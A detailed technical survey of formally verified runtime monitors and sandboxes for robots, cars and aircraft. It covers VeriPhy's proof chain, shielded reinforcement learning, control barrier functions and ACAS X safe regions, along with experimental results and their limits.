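The theorem about interval arithmetic states that a result of "true" or "false" is also correct for the exact numbers, but it doesn't cover "unknown". The program therefore has to treat an unknown controller check as a refusal and apply the fallback action, since the true distance may be 19.6 or 20. Line 3 of the sandbox always allows the fallback, so the safety proof already covers this case. If the plant monitor returns "unknown", the program reports a violation.

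An unknown part doesn't always make the whole formula unknown. If the controller requests v⁺ = 0, the second alternative in the monitor is true, and "unknown or true" is true. If it requests a positive speed, the second alternative is false, and "unknown or false" remains unknown.

Whole numbers can also overflow. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2,000,000,000 + 2,000,000,000 wraps round to −294,967,296, which would make a large distance negative or a long stopping distance appear harmless. VeriPhy first computes each result in 64 bits, then replaces any out-of-range value with a marker for plus or minus infinity.

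The chosen units keep the robot's numbers small and exact. Multiplying time in milliseconds by speed in millimetres per second gives a whole number of micrometres. The largest distance in the robot experiments, 75 centimetres, is 750,000 micrometres, which fits in 20 bits.

### What each tool proves

VeriPhy uses three provers because no single one could handle the whole path from differential equations to machine code. It also uses the CakeML language's compiler, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

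| Tool | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| KeYmaera X | The model and the sandbox are safe when computed with exact real numbers. |
| Isabelle/HOL | Interval arithmetic gives no wrong "true" or "false", and a separate checker accepts only valid dL proofs. |
| HOL4 | The sandbox written in CakeML does only what the hybrid program allows. |
| CakeML compiler | The machine code behaves like the CakeML program. |

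KeYmaera X can prove statements in dL but not about 32-bit numbers. Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose prover, already had a formal definition of dL and a library for machine arithmetic. Bohrer and colleagues extended KeYmaera X to export its proofs in full, and verified a checker for them in Isabelle/HOL. A sandbox proof has around 200,000 steps, which would take days to check in Isabelle/HOL, so they translated the checker into HOL4 by hand and compiled it with CakeML. The compiled checker took 6.5 seconds to check the proof for the corridor robot.

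The CakeML program replaces each arbitrary assignment with a call to external code. Six external functions read the constants, read the sensors, call the untrusted controller, drive the motors, decide whether to continue, and handle a violation. The program also clears unused memory in every cycle, because a long clean-up at an unpredictable moment could delay the next decision beyond ε.

Together, the proofs connect the running code to the safety theorem. Every run of the machine code matches a run of the CakeML program, which matches a run of the sandbox in interval arithmetic. That run in turn matches a run with exact numbers, which ends in a safe state. The theorem assumes that something eventually stops the loop. It allows the program to exit early if the precondition fails, the plant monitor fails or memory runs out.

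### What remains to be trusted

Bohrer and colleagues list the parts that their proofs take for granted:

- The cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, about 12,000 lines of code, must be free of errors that would let them accept a false theorem. An error in KeYmaera X alone would not be enough to let a false safety proof through, because the second checker would have to miss it too.
- The hand translation from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4 must be accurate.
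- The parser that reads exported proofs must be correct. It is simple, and the checker prints the theorem it has checked, so a person can compare the two.
- The solvers that decide arithmetic questions must give correct answers. The checker accepts those answers without rechecking them.
- The untrusted controller must not be able to write to the sandbox's memory. Otherwise it could change the speed after the monitor had approved it.
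- The sensor and motor drivers must do what their specifications state. In particular, the sensor reading must equal the true value.

Later work addresses some of these items. Scharager, Cordwell and colleagues verified a procedure in Isabelle/HOL that eliminates quantifiers from formulas with linear and quadratic terms (*Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic*, 2021). They ran it on 378 benchmark problems alongside four established tools and found inconsistencies in some of those tools, so solver errors are a practical concern. Kosaian, Tan and Platzer verified a procedure that works for every formula of real arithmetic (*A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL*, 2022).

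An operating system can enforce memory separation. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a drone that combines runtime monitoring with isolation based on seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel. The design can be retrofitted to existing drones without having to trust their flight software.

The assumption about sensors is harder to satisfy. VeriPhy enters each reading as an interval whose two ends are equal, which treats the sensor as exact. Bohrer and colleagues note that wider intervals could in principle represent sensor error.

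### The robot experiments

The experiments used a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi computer, a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a laser distance sensor. The sensor could be wrong by up to 3 centimetres and detected obstacles about 94 percent of the time. A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, most of it spent on the sensor's Python driver. The robot needed about 2.5 centimetres to stop from top speed, and Bohrer and colleagues built this margin into the distance reading to imitate the model, in which the robot stops instantly.

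The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 centimetres per second. One untrusted controller kept to the chosen speed and stopped in time. The other was deliberately faulty and jumped to top speed near the obstacle. The obstacle stood still in some runs and moved towards the robot or away from it in others.

The correct controller never triggered the controller monitor. With the faulty controller, the fallback began about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it and stopped close to where the obstacle ended up. When the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it.

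Bohrer and colleagues also connected the sandbox to a simulated robot with a longest cycle of 220 milliseconds, giving a threshold ε·V of 5.5 centimetres. They made the controller continually request top speed from a distance of about 50 centimetres, and the fallback began just before top speed would have become unsafe. Small disturbances did not trigger the plant monitor, but large ones did, as did an obstacle moving towards the robot. Stopping the robot then kept it safe, although the theorem no longer guaranteed safety.

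These runs show that the generated code is fast and precise enough for a real machine and doesn't stop it needlessly. They are weaker evidence about safety on harder tasks, because the robot was slow and drove in a straight line. The proof also doesn't cover the missed obstacles or the 3-centimetre sensor error, and a safety margin of about 3 centimetres had to compensate for the error.

### Following a curved path

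In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) applied VeriPhy to a car that accelerates, brakes and steers. They called their earlier robot overly simplistic. The car follows a series of *waypoints*, each with a position, a curvature for the path leading to it, and a minimum and maximum arrival speed. No car follows an arc exactly, so in the model each path extends a tolerance r to either side, and the car has arrived when it is within r of the waypoint.

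The envelope has to ensure that the car can still slow down in time. On a straight path, the monitor accepts an acceleration a if the speed stays within the upper limit w throughout the next cycle, or if

```
v·ε + a·ε²/2  +  ((v + a·ε)² − w²)/(2B)  +  r   ≤   distance to the waypoint
```

This is the earlier test for a car facing a wall, except that the car only has to slow to speed w and keeps a margin of r. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second may have to reach a waypoint at no more than 5 metres per second, with a cycle of 0.5 seconds, braking at 5 metres per second squared and a margin of 1 metre. Coasting for another cycle would take 5 metres and braking 7.5 metres, so with the margin, the car may coast only if the waypoint is at least 13.5 metres away. On a curve, the car might take the shorter inner edge of the widened path, so the model multiplies the coasting and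 braking distances by (1 + |k|·r)², where k is the curvature. For a curve with a radius of 10 metres, the requirement rises to about 16.1 metres. A matching condition ensures that the car can speed up in time to reach the lower speed limit.

The safety theorem states that the car obeys the speed limits whenever it is within r of the waypoint, and its invariant ensures that the car stays close to the path. A parked car would satisfy such a theorem, so Bohrer and colleagues also proved that, however long the car has been driving, if it is still moving and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of allowed accelerations takes it to the waypoint at a permitted speed. In dL this is a diamond formula inside a box formula. The proof gives a strategy in which the car accelerates if it is too slow, brakes if it is too fast, and otherwise holds its speed, so that the distance to the waypoint keeps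 shrinking.

The safety proof took 279 manual interactions and the second proof 589, mostly to simplify formulas for the prover. Both proofs keep the tolerance, cycle length and braking power as symbols, so engineers can generate a monitor for another car of the same type without a new proof.

The tests used a tolerance of 1 metre and ran in AirSim, a driving simulator with more detailed physics than the model. The untrusted controllers were a crude controller that always steers hard left or hard right and three versions of a *PD controller*, which steers more strongly the further the car is from its intended path. Amateur human drivers provided a comparison. The table lists the speeds and how often each monitor failed.

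| Course | Driver | Average speed | Controller monitor failed | Plant monitor failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | Slowest PD | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Medium turns | Fastest PD | 12.6 m/s | 0.2% | 14% |
| Medium turns | Human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | Slowest PD | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Tight turns | Fastest PD | 4.7 m/s | 4.7% | 11% |
| Tight turns | Human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21.1% |
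| Wide, fast curves | All PD versions | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide, fast curves | Human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

The controllers rarely chose a forbidden action. The plant monitor's check failed far more often, because the simulated car did not move exactly as the model predicted. Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations in any run. They conclude that the guarantee applied most of the time, which is true of the PD controllers on the two slower courses. On the fast course, the plant monitor's check passed only about a third of the time, so the lack of violations there was due more to the fallback and luck than to the theorem. The crude controller could not complete that course.

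The study also assumes perfect sensing and safe waypoints from the planner. If a waypoint lies behind a wall, the monitor will allow driving into the wall.

### Other routes from monitor to code

VeriPhy uses whole numbers, but much control software uses floating-point numbers. *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code* (Titolo, Moscato and Muñoz, 2020) describes tools that bound the rounding error in advance. The tools turn a specification over real numbers into a C program and replace each test whose result rounding could change with a stricter one. For example, if a computed value may be off by as much as e, the program treats the true value as at least zero only when the computed value is at least e. When neither outcome is certain, the program issues a warning and stops. A sandbox could respond to this warning as VeriPhy responds to "unknown".

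Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues (2025), in *HELIX*, took a floating-point monitor for a ground robot almost all the way to machine code. The robot may proceed only if

```
d  >  v²/(2b)  +  V·v/b  +  (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))
```

Here b is the braking power, A is the maximum acceleration, and V is now the top speed of a moving obstacle. The right side adds the robot's braking distance, the obstacle's movement in the meantime, and the effect of one more cycle at full acceleration. An earlier proof in KeYmaera X had shown that this condition is safe.

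Zaliva and colleagues allow the compiled monitor to stop the robot unnecessarily, but it must never let the robot proceed when the exact formula would not. For speeds up to 20 metres per second and positions within 5 kilometres, they calculated that rounding can shift the two sides of the formula by at most 1.11 × 10⁻¹² metres in total, far less than the width of an atom. The compiled monitor therefore requires that much extra distance.

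HELIX also rearranges the calculation to make it faster and proves each rearrangement correct. The proofs are about 80,000 lines long and written for the prover Coq. They end at LLVM IR, a low-level language that a conventional compiler then translates into machine code. No verified compiler existed for that last step. VeriPhy's proof, by contrast, extends to the machine code.

Checking each of a compiler's outputs can take less work than verifying the compiler itself. NASA's Copilot system generates C monitors for experimental drones and rovers from short specifications. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that runs alongside the Copilot compiler. For each monitor, it proves that the specification and the C program stay in matching states at every step and so raise the same alarms. The project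 took just under a year.

The verifier found several bugs in Copilot, including memory errors and wrong C code. In one case, the generated code computed the sign of zero as 1, while the specification language defines it as 0. The developers have fixed these bugs. The proofs cover only the translation, so an engineer still has to show that the specification describes the right safety condition.

*From Timed Automata to Go* (2025) focuses on deadlines. Its models are *timed automata*, state machines with clocks, which the model checker UPPAAL verifies in advance. A translator turns them into Go programs and adds monitors that enforce the timing limits at runtime, even when the programs work with unverified older components. In a case study of an industrial control system, the monitors detected and mitigated delays caused by these components. Timed automata can express a limit such as t ≤ ε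 but not the motion of a braking car, so this method covers the timing assumption in a plant model, and the physics requires other tools.

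## From 2018: reinforcement learning restricted to allowed actions

VeriPhy's sandbox works with any untrusted controller, even one that changes while the machine runs. *Reinforcement learning* produces such controllers. A program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour actions with high rewards. The agent finds out what an action does by taking it, so an agent controlling a real car may have to crash it to learn to avoid crashing. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that safety matters throughout learning as well as for the finished controller.

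### Learning inside the controller monitor

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used the ModelPlex monitors to protect an agent while it learns. In their method, *justified speculative control*, the agent chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitor. It may leave that set only when the model monitor reports that the last change of state does not fit the model. With CM for the controller monitor and MM for the model monitor, the algorithm is:

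```
previous := current := initial state;  action := none
repeat until the run ends:
    if MM(previous, action, current):
        action := choose from {a : CM(current, a)}
    else:
        action := choose from all actions
    previous := current
    current  := state that follows the action
    learn from (previous, action, current)
```

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can supply the steps "choose" and "learn". In the first cycle nothing has happened yet, so MM counts as true.

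The `else` branch is the speculative part. When the plant monitor fails, VeriPhy's program leaves its loop, whereas here the agent gets more freedom. Suppose the water tank's pipes are connected the wrong way round. When the tank is full, the controller monitor allows only the drain action, which now fills the tank further. Once the model has proved wrong, its list of safe actions is no longer justified and may not include the action that would help.

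The safety theorem has three assumptions:

- Somebody has proved the model safe.
- The run starts in a state that satisfies the model's initial condition.
- The model is accurate, so whenever it allows an action, the state that really follows is one that the plant model could reach.

If the model is accurate, the model monitor's check never fails, so the agent takes only allowed actions and every cycle preserves the loop invariant. Every state the agent visits while learning is therefore safe, whichever learning algorithm it uses.

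This argument doesn't cover the `else` branch. It also requires a model monitor that never raises a false alarm. In an ordinary sandbox, a false alarm only reduces performance, but here it releases the agent from all restrictions.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car following another car. The agent could brake, accelerate or keep its speed relative to the car ahead. It used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the estimated long-term reward of each action in each state. After training, they ran the learned *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each state, from 12,848 starting states. They left out states from which even full braking would end in a crash.

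| Training steps | Method | Crashed | Fell behind | Kept a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Restricted | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | Restricted | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Ordinary | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | Restricted | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

After 100,000 steps, ordinary Q-learning crashed from 82 percent of the starting states. The restricted agent never crashed, but it fell behind the car ahead from 96 percent of them. Fulton and Platzer write that their method falls behind less often than ordinary learning, but in their counts it does so more than five times as often. In many of those cases the ordinary agent would have crashed instead. Among the starts without a crash, the restricted agent kept a steady distance in 3.7 percent and the ordinary agent in 3.1 percent. The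 counts are good evidence that the restricted agent is safer, but only weak evidence that it learns faster.

Fulton and Platzer then deliberately made the model inaccurate by having the simulator move the cars 2 units closer together with a probability of 5 percent. The theorem no longer applied, but the restricted agent crashed from only 3 to 7 starting states, depending on the length of training, while the ordinary agent crashed from more than 10,500.

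They also tried a variant that turns the model monitor into a measure of distance and, when the agent is outside the modelled states, rewards it for getting closer to them. With a 50 percent probability of disturbance, the number of starting states that led to a crash fell from 41 to 34. At 5 percent it fell from 3 to 2, a difference too small to mean much.

### Several candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) restored a guarantee for cases where engineers can list in advance how the model might be wrong. The agent starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. It takes only actions that every remaining candidate allows, and discards a candidate as soon as an observation contradicts it.

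Suppose the one-litre tank holds 0.4 litres, the cycle lasts 2 seconds, and nobody knows whether the valve delivers the requested inflow (the first model) or twice as much (the second). The first model allows requests of up to 0.3 litres per second and the second up to 0.15, so the agent must stay at or below 0.15. It requests 0.1. The first model predicts a level of 0.6 litres at the next reading, and the second predicts 0.8. If the sensor shows 0.6, the agent discards the second model, and the limit at the new level is 0.2 litres per second instead of 0.1.

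The theorem guarantees safety if one of the starting models is accurate. That model always passes its own model monitor, so the agent never discards it and never takes an action it forbids. The theorem also assumes that the remaining models share at least one allowed action in each state. If observations refute all the models, none is left to forbid an action, so the algorithm permits every action. Sensor noise could cause this by making observations contradict the accurate model, unless that model includes the noise.

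A second version of the algorithm looks for actions that can rule out a candidate model. In the example, closing both valves would leave the level at 0.4 litres under both models, so it would rule out neither. If every state has an action that all candidates allow and that rules out a given wrong model, the probability that this model remains a candidate tends to zero.

Fulton and Platzer wrote programs that generate candidates by changing a model and its proof together. One adds a disturbance to the differential equations and tightens the controller's tests to match. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

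They compared the method with justified speculative control on the car-following task, multiplying the acceleration by an unknown factor that could change between runs. Over 1,000 training runs, the agent with several models had no crashes and collected more reward than justified speculative control, which had 204 crashes. They had translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the experiment tested the algorithm, but VeriPhy's guarantee did not cover the code.

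*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also builds on justified speculative control. It keeps the structure of a single proof and adapts bounded parameters within it.

### Shields computed as games

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, arrived at a similar design without differential equations. Their *shield* restricts or corrects the agent's actions. A program computes the shield from a safety rule and a finite model of the agent's surroundings.

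The program treats safety as a game. In each round, the environment makes a move, such as letting the water level drop, and the system answers with an action. The system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. Its *winning region* W is the set of states from which it can avoid losing forever:

```
W := all safe states
repeat until W stops changing:
    remove every state in which the environment has a move
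    that leaves the system no action leading back into W
```

The loop must stop because the model has finitely many states. The shield then allows exactly the actions that lead to a state in W.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open inlet adds 1 to 2 litres per second, and customers draw up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the inlet valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the inlet above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the inlet open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres after the inlet closes before it may open again.

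The winning region serves the same purpose as the loop invariant in a dL proof, but the program finds it by search. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield is as permissive as the finite model allows, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation. However, the engineer has to divide the physical world into finitely many states and, unlike with a ModelPlex formula, a new tank size requires a new computation.

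In one experiment, the agent learned the Atari submarine game *Seaquest* from screen images, but the shield read the oxygen level, depth and number of divers on board directly from the simulator. A camera on a real machine does not provide such values directly. According to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), formally constrained learning, including justified speculative control, has a related drawback because its agents learn only over "handcrafted symbolic state spaces".

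### Wrong assumptions and uncertain models

If the environment does something that the finite model rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield then allows every action, much like the `else` branch of justified speculative control. This is consistent with the proof, which establishes safety only in environments that fit the model, but it leaves the agent unprotected in environments that don't.

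In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) repair the shield instead. One of their test cases is a mine pump that must run after high water and be off after methane appears, because it could ignite the gas. The original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When a checking program detects both at once, it pauses the agent. A second program then weakens the assumption to fit the observation and tests whether any shield can still enforce the requirements. If none can, it weakens the requirements too. In this case, the pump must run after high water unless there is methane.

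They trained agents under the original assumption and then violated it. The best agent with a static shield met the requirements in every training run but in no evaluation run. With the repaired shield, the agent met them in both training and evaluation, with a similar reward (−765 against −747, where higher is better). In *Seaquest*, where oxygen suddenly ran out twice as fast as the model assumed, the repaired shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every evaluation run, while the static shield never did.

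"Satisfied" here refers to the repaired requirements. This is reasonable for the pump, since no controller can run it and keep it off at the same time, but an engineer may not want a program to decide which safety requirement to relax. Georgescu and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantees may fail at the moment of the violation.

Other shields allow for uncertainty from the start. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) studies environments whose transition probabilities are known only from samples. The user sets a limit on the probability of ever breaking the safety rule, and the shield lets each action use up part of that limit.

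Suppose an action led to state A in 10 of 20 trials and to state B in the other 10. The risk of a later violation is 2 percent from A and 8 percent from B, so the observed frequencies give an average risk of 5 percent. But with only 20 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of reaching B is 27 to 73 percent, so the risk could be as high as 6.4 percent. If the remaining budget is 6 percent, a shield based on observed frequencies allows the action and a robust shield blocks it. After 2,000 trials with the same even split, the worst case falls to about 5.1 percent, and the robust shield also allows the action.

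Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield respects the limit whenever the true probabilities lie within the estimated ranges. In tests on three simulated tasks, the robust shields met the required level of safety, while shields based on observed frequencies often missed it at small or moderate sample sizes. The robust shields received lower rewards at small sample sizes, and sometimes the ranges were so wide that no shield existed. The safety rates were measured over only 15 evaluation runs for each of three random seeds.

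Hashimoto and colleagues estimate the safe states themselves from recorded data. For each state, their method computes a cautious estimate of the probability that the agent can stay safe for a given number of steps. Their theorem certifies this estimate for a set of states chosen without looking at the data. In practice, the method also uses the same data to help choose the set and update it during learning. The theorem does not cover this online version without a further proof, so they call it a "practical data-driven shielding template".

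### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

Some safety rules concern how a state changes. For example, hard braking can hurt a passenger even if the car never hits anything. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) compute shields for limits on speed, acceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes.

In a finite model with one position per time step, speed is the difference between two successive positions, and acceleration is the difference between two successive speeds. Suppose a car must not pass position 20 and its speed may change by at most 2 per step. If it has moved from 12 to 16, its speed is 4, so it can slow to 2, reach 18 and stop there. If it has moved from 10 to 16, its speed is 6, and even with the strongest permitted braking it reaches 20 and then 22. Whether the car can stop in time from position 16 therefore depends on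 its previous position, so the shield has to store that position too.

In general, a limit on the k-th rate of change requires remembering k positions, including the current one, and Cano and colleagues prove that fewer are not enough for some rules. The number of position sequences grows quickly with k, so their faster algorithm starts with the position rule, discards the positions from which the car can't be kept safe, and then adds speed, acceleration and jerk one at a time. On a grid with limits up to the fourth rate of change, this took 24 seconds, while computing everything at once exceeded the 60-second time limit. For a faster car with looser limits, the early stages discarded nothing and both methods ran out of time.

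Hybrid programs avoid this problem by treating speed and acceleration as variables of their own. The monitor for the car facing a wall did not have to store earlier positions because it could read the speed directly.

### Removing, replacing or projecting a refused action

The designer also has to decide what happens when the agent's preferred action is not allowed. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three approaches. *Removal*, also called masking, excludes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. *Replacement* lets the agent choose freely and substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. *Projection* substitutes the allowed action closest to the agent's choice.

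Take the earlier 10-litre tank with its 2-second cycle. At 9 litres, the envelope allows flows from −1 to 0.5 litres per second. An agent that keeps the water warm by adding hot water can choose among five flows and has learned these values:

| Flow (l/s) | Estimated value | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | no |
| 0.5 | 4 | yes |
| 0 | 3 | yes |
| −0.5 | 6 | yes |
| −1 | 2 | yes |

The agent's highest-ranked action is to add water at the full rate. Its second-ranked action is to drain a little, which makes room for a strong inflow later.

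| Method | Flow carried out | Level after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.5, the best of the four allowed flows | 8 litres |
| Replacement | 0, the fallback action | 9 litres |
| Projection | 0.5, the allowed flow closest to 1 | 10 litres |

All three results are safe. Removal makes the best use of what the agent has learned, but it requires checking every available action, which is hard when the actions form a continuous range. Justified speculative control uses removal with a small set of actions. Replacement needs only one safe action, as in the Simplex architecture and VeriPhy. Projection stays close to the agent's choice, but the closest safe action isn't always the best one. In this example, projection fills the tank to the brim, so the agent can't add any water in the next cycle.

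Alshiekh and colleagues propose a compromise between removal and replacement. The agent submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. With the list 1, −0.5, 0.5, the tank would drain at 0.5 litres per second. Jin and colleagues report that replacement performed best in an earlier benchmark, and say it is often the easiest approach to implement.

*Control barrier functions* are a common way to do projection in continuous control. Such a function h is at least zero in safe states, and the filter requires that it never fall too fast in relation to its current value:

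```
h′ ≥ −γ·h
```

For the tank, h can be the room left, m − x. Its rate of change is −f, so the condition becomes f ≤ γ·(m − x), and the filter picks the nearest flow that satisfies it. With γ = 1/ε, this limit equals the upper limit of the tank's envelope.

The basic theory assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. With γ = 1, the condition allows an inflow of 1 litre per second at 9 litres. This is safe if the filter keeps lowering the flow as the tank fills, but a controller that holds the flow for two seconds would push the level to 11 litres. The condition also doesn't restrict a controller that chooses a car's acceleration when h is the car's distance from a wall, because h′ then depends only on the car's speed. For such cases, Cano and colleagues point to high-order control barrier functions, which also use further rates of change.

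Intervening only at the last moment has a drawback under all three approaches. Jin and colleagues warn that a robot may oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. Their own shield checks whether the agent's policy stays safe for several steps. If not, it simulates how the agent and the shield would act together and uses the results to choose a better safe action. In grid-world tests, looking only a few steps ahead was sometimes enough to find the best path.

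### Whether a protected agent learns to be safe

A common objection is that an agent trained under protection may never learn to act safely without it. If unsafe actions are removed from its choices, the agent never sees their consequences, so it has no reason to rate them badly. If unsafe actions are replaced, the result depends on which action the learning algorithm credits with the reward. Suppose the agent requests a flow of 1 and the shield carries out 0. If the algorithm credits the requested flow, the agent can come to rate that request as good. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this, since the agent then "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", and conclude that the shield must stay on after training.

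The alternative is to punish the agent for each refused request. The agent then learns that the request was bad without having a real accident, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that its final policy may still contain unsafe actions. Punishment can also harm performance. In one of their grid worlds, only the agent that submitted ranked lists of three actions and received no punishment found the best path.

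The mine-pump experiment gives some support to the objection. After 200,000 training steps, the repaired shield still overrode the agent in 19 percent of evaluation steps. But the evaluation included combinations of water and methane that never occurred in training, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of protection.

There is more evidence that protection helps the agent learn its task. In Alshiekh and colleagues' driving simulation, the shielded agent learned faster and never crashed, whereas the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also reached the best policy sooner in the hot-water tank. In *Seaquest*, the shield made no difference to the score. In principle, protection need not prevent learning, because a fixed shield is part of the environment from the agent's point of view. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments therefore also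 converges with a shield, provided the agent can observe the shield's state and the shield's rule for choosing replacement actions doesn't change.

Georgescu and colleagues also trained agents without a shield, using two standard methods that build safety limits into the learning objective. In the mine, these agents met the requirements in every training run but in only about 1 percent of evaluation runs, after the assumption about methane had failed. In *Seaquest*, they stayed safe under the changed conditions but scored 20 and 22 points, compared with 59 for the agent with the repaired shield.

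These experiments don't show how an agent trained with a shield would behave without it, because Alshiekh and colleagues and Georgescu and colleagues kept their shields active during evaluation. Fulton and Platzer's guarantee for a policy taken out of the learning process also requires a fallback policy already known to be safe. If the shield stays on and its model is accurate, what the agent has learned affects only performance. It affects safety when the model fails, because justified speculative control and the original shields then lift their restrictions and let the agent choose among actions it may never have tried.

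## 2022 to 2025: computing envelopes that permit as much as possible

An untrusted controller can never do better than its envelope allows, however much it has learned. A crude envelope can rule out safe actions, as it does for the corridor robot in the VeriPhy example, whose cycles last at most 0.5 seconds. The monitor's test assumes the robot is moving at top speed, so at 0.15 metres from the wall it rejects even 0.1 metres per second, which would be safe.

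Testing the requested speed instead of the top speed fixes this:

```
crude:    (d ≥ ε·V ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V)  ∨  v⁺ = 0
better:   0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V  ∧  d ≥ ε·v⁺
```

At 0.15 metres from the wall, the better test allows every speed up to 0.3 metres per second. This is the highest safe limit, because at any higher speed the robot would hit the wall during a full-length cycle.

One envelope is more *permissive* than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. The ideal is the most permissive envelope that is still safe, but it has no safety margin beyond what the model includes. Under the better test, the robot may drive at 0.3 metres per second and arrive exactly at the wall, so a cycle that lasts 10 percent too long ends in a collision. Engineers therefore have to include delays and disturbances in the model, because they can no longer rely on the extra margin that a cruder test left.

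The same ideal is much older in the control of discrete systems, which jump between separate states. In the 1980s, Ramadge and Wonham developed *supervisory control theory* for such systems, dividing events into controllable ones, which a supervisor may forbid, and uncontrollable ones, such as a sensor reading, which it may not forbid. In *Maximally Permissive Controlled System Synthesis for Modal Logic*, van Hulst, Reniers and Fokkink (2014) require the supervised system to meet its requirements, add no new behaviour and leave every reachable uncontrollable event possible. It must also include the behaviour of every other solution, which makes it maximally permissive. One possible requirement is freedom from deadlock, meaning that some next step always exists.

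Their program repeatedly removes steps that lead to states where the requirements cannot hold, until no such steps remain. This works because the model has finitely many steps. A car has infinitely many positions and speeds, so for a long time engineers working with differential equations had to find the conditions of their envelopes by hand.

### Safe regions for aircraft advisories

The largest of these handmade envelopes is for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to change or keep the aircraft's vertical speed, for example to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The aim is to prevent *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

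The advisories come from a large table of scores. An optimisation program computed the scores by weighing the risk of a near collision against the nuisance of unnecessary advisories. Researchers later trained neural networks to replace such tables. One part of the table has more than 38 million points. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) judged it infeasible to verify every point directly, so they derived a *safe region* for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents a near collision. Together these regions form a control envelope whose actions are advisories.

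To construct a region, they consider the weakest response that still complies with the advisory. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, the pilot must accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. The weakest response traces a parabola followed by a straight line, and every other permitted response keeps the aircraft on or above this path. The other aircraft, the intruder, is therefore safe if

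```
for all t ≥ 0:   |r − c·t| > 500   ∨   h − n(t) < −100
```

Here r is the horizontal distance in feet, c is the closing speed, h is the intruder's height relative to the pilot's aircraft, and n(t) is the height gained on the weakest path after t seconds. For an aircraft that starts in level flight, n(t) is about 25t − 39 once the aircraft reaches the advised rate.

Suppose the two aircraft are at the same height, 8,500 feet apart and closing at 800 feet per second. They come within 500 feet horizontally after 10 seconds. By then the climbing aircraft has gained about 211 feet, so the advisory is safe. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, it gains only 86 feet and a near collision follows. The full model allows for this delay and lets the pilot accelerate in the wrong direction during it, at up to a third of gravity.

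The condition refers to every future moment, which suits the safety proof but not a comparison with millions of table entries. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived the region's borders from the geometry, wrote them as inequalities for six cases, and proved in KeYmaera that the inequalities are equivalent to the original condition. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses this work to show how a safety theorem carries over from the original condition to the inequalities.

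The comparison found parts of the table that are provably safe and situations in which following the advice could lead to a near collision. Jeannin and colleagues reported these situations to the developers. The regions require each advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, but the real system can issue a new advisory every second and may strengthen or reverse the previous one in time. A conflict with the regions therefore doesn't prove that ACAS X is dangerous. An envelope that is too strict produces false alarms in a design review, as it does in a monitor.

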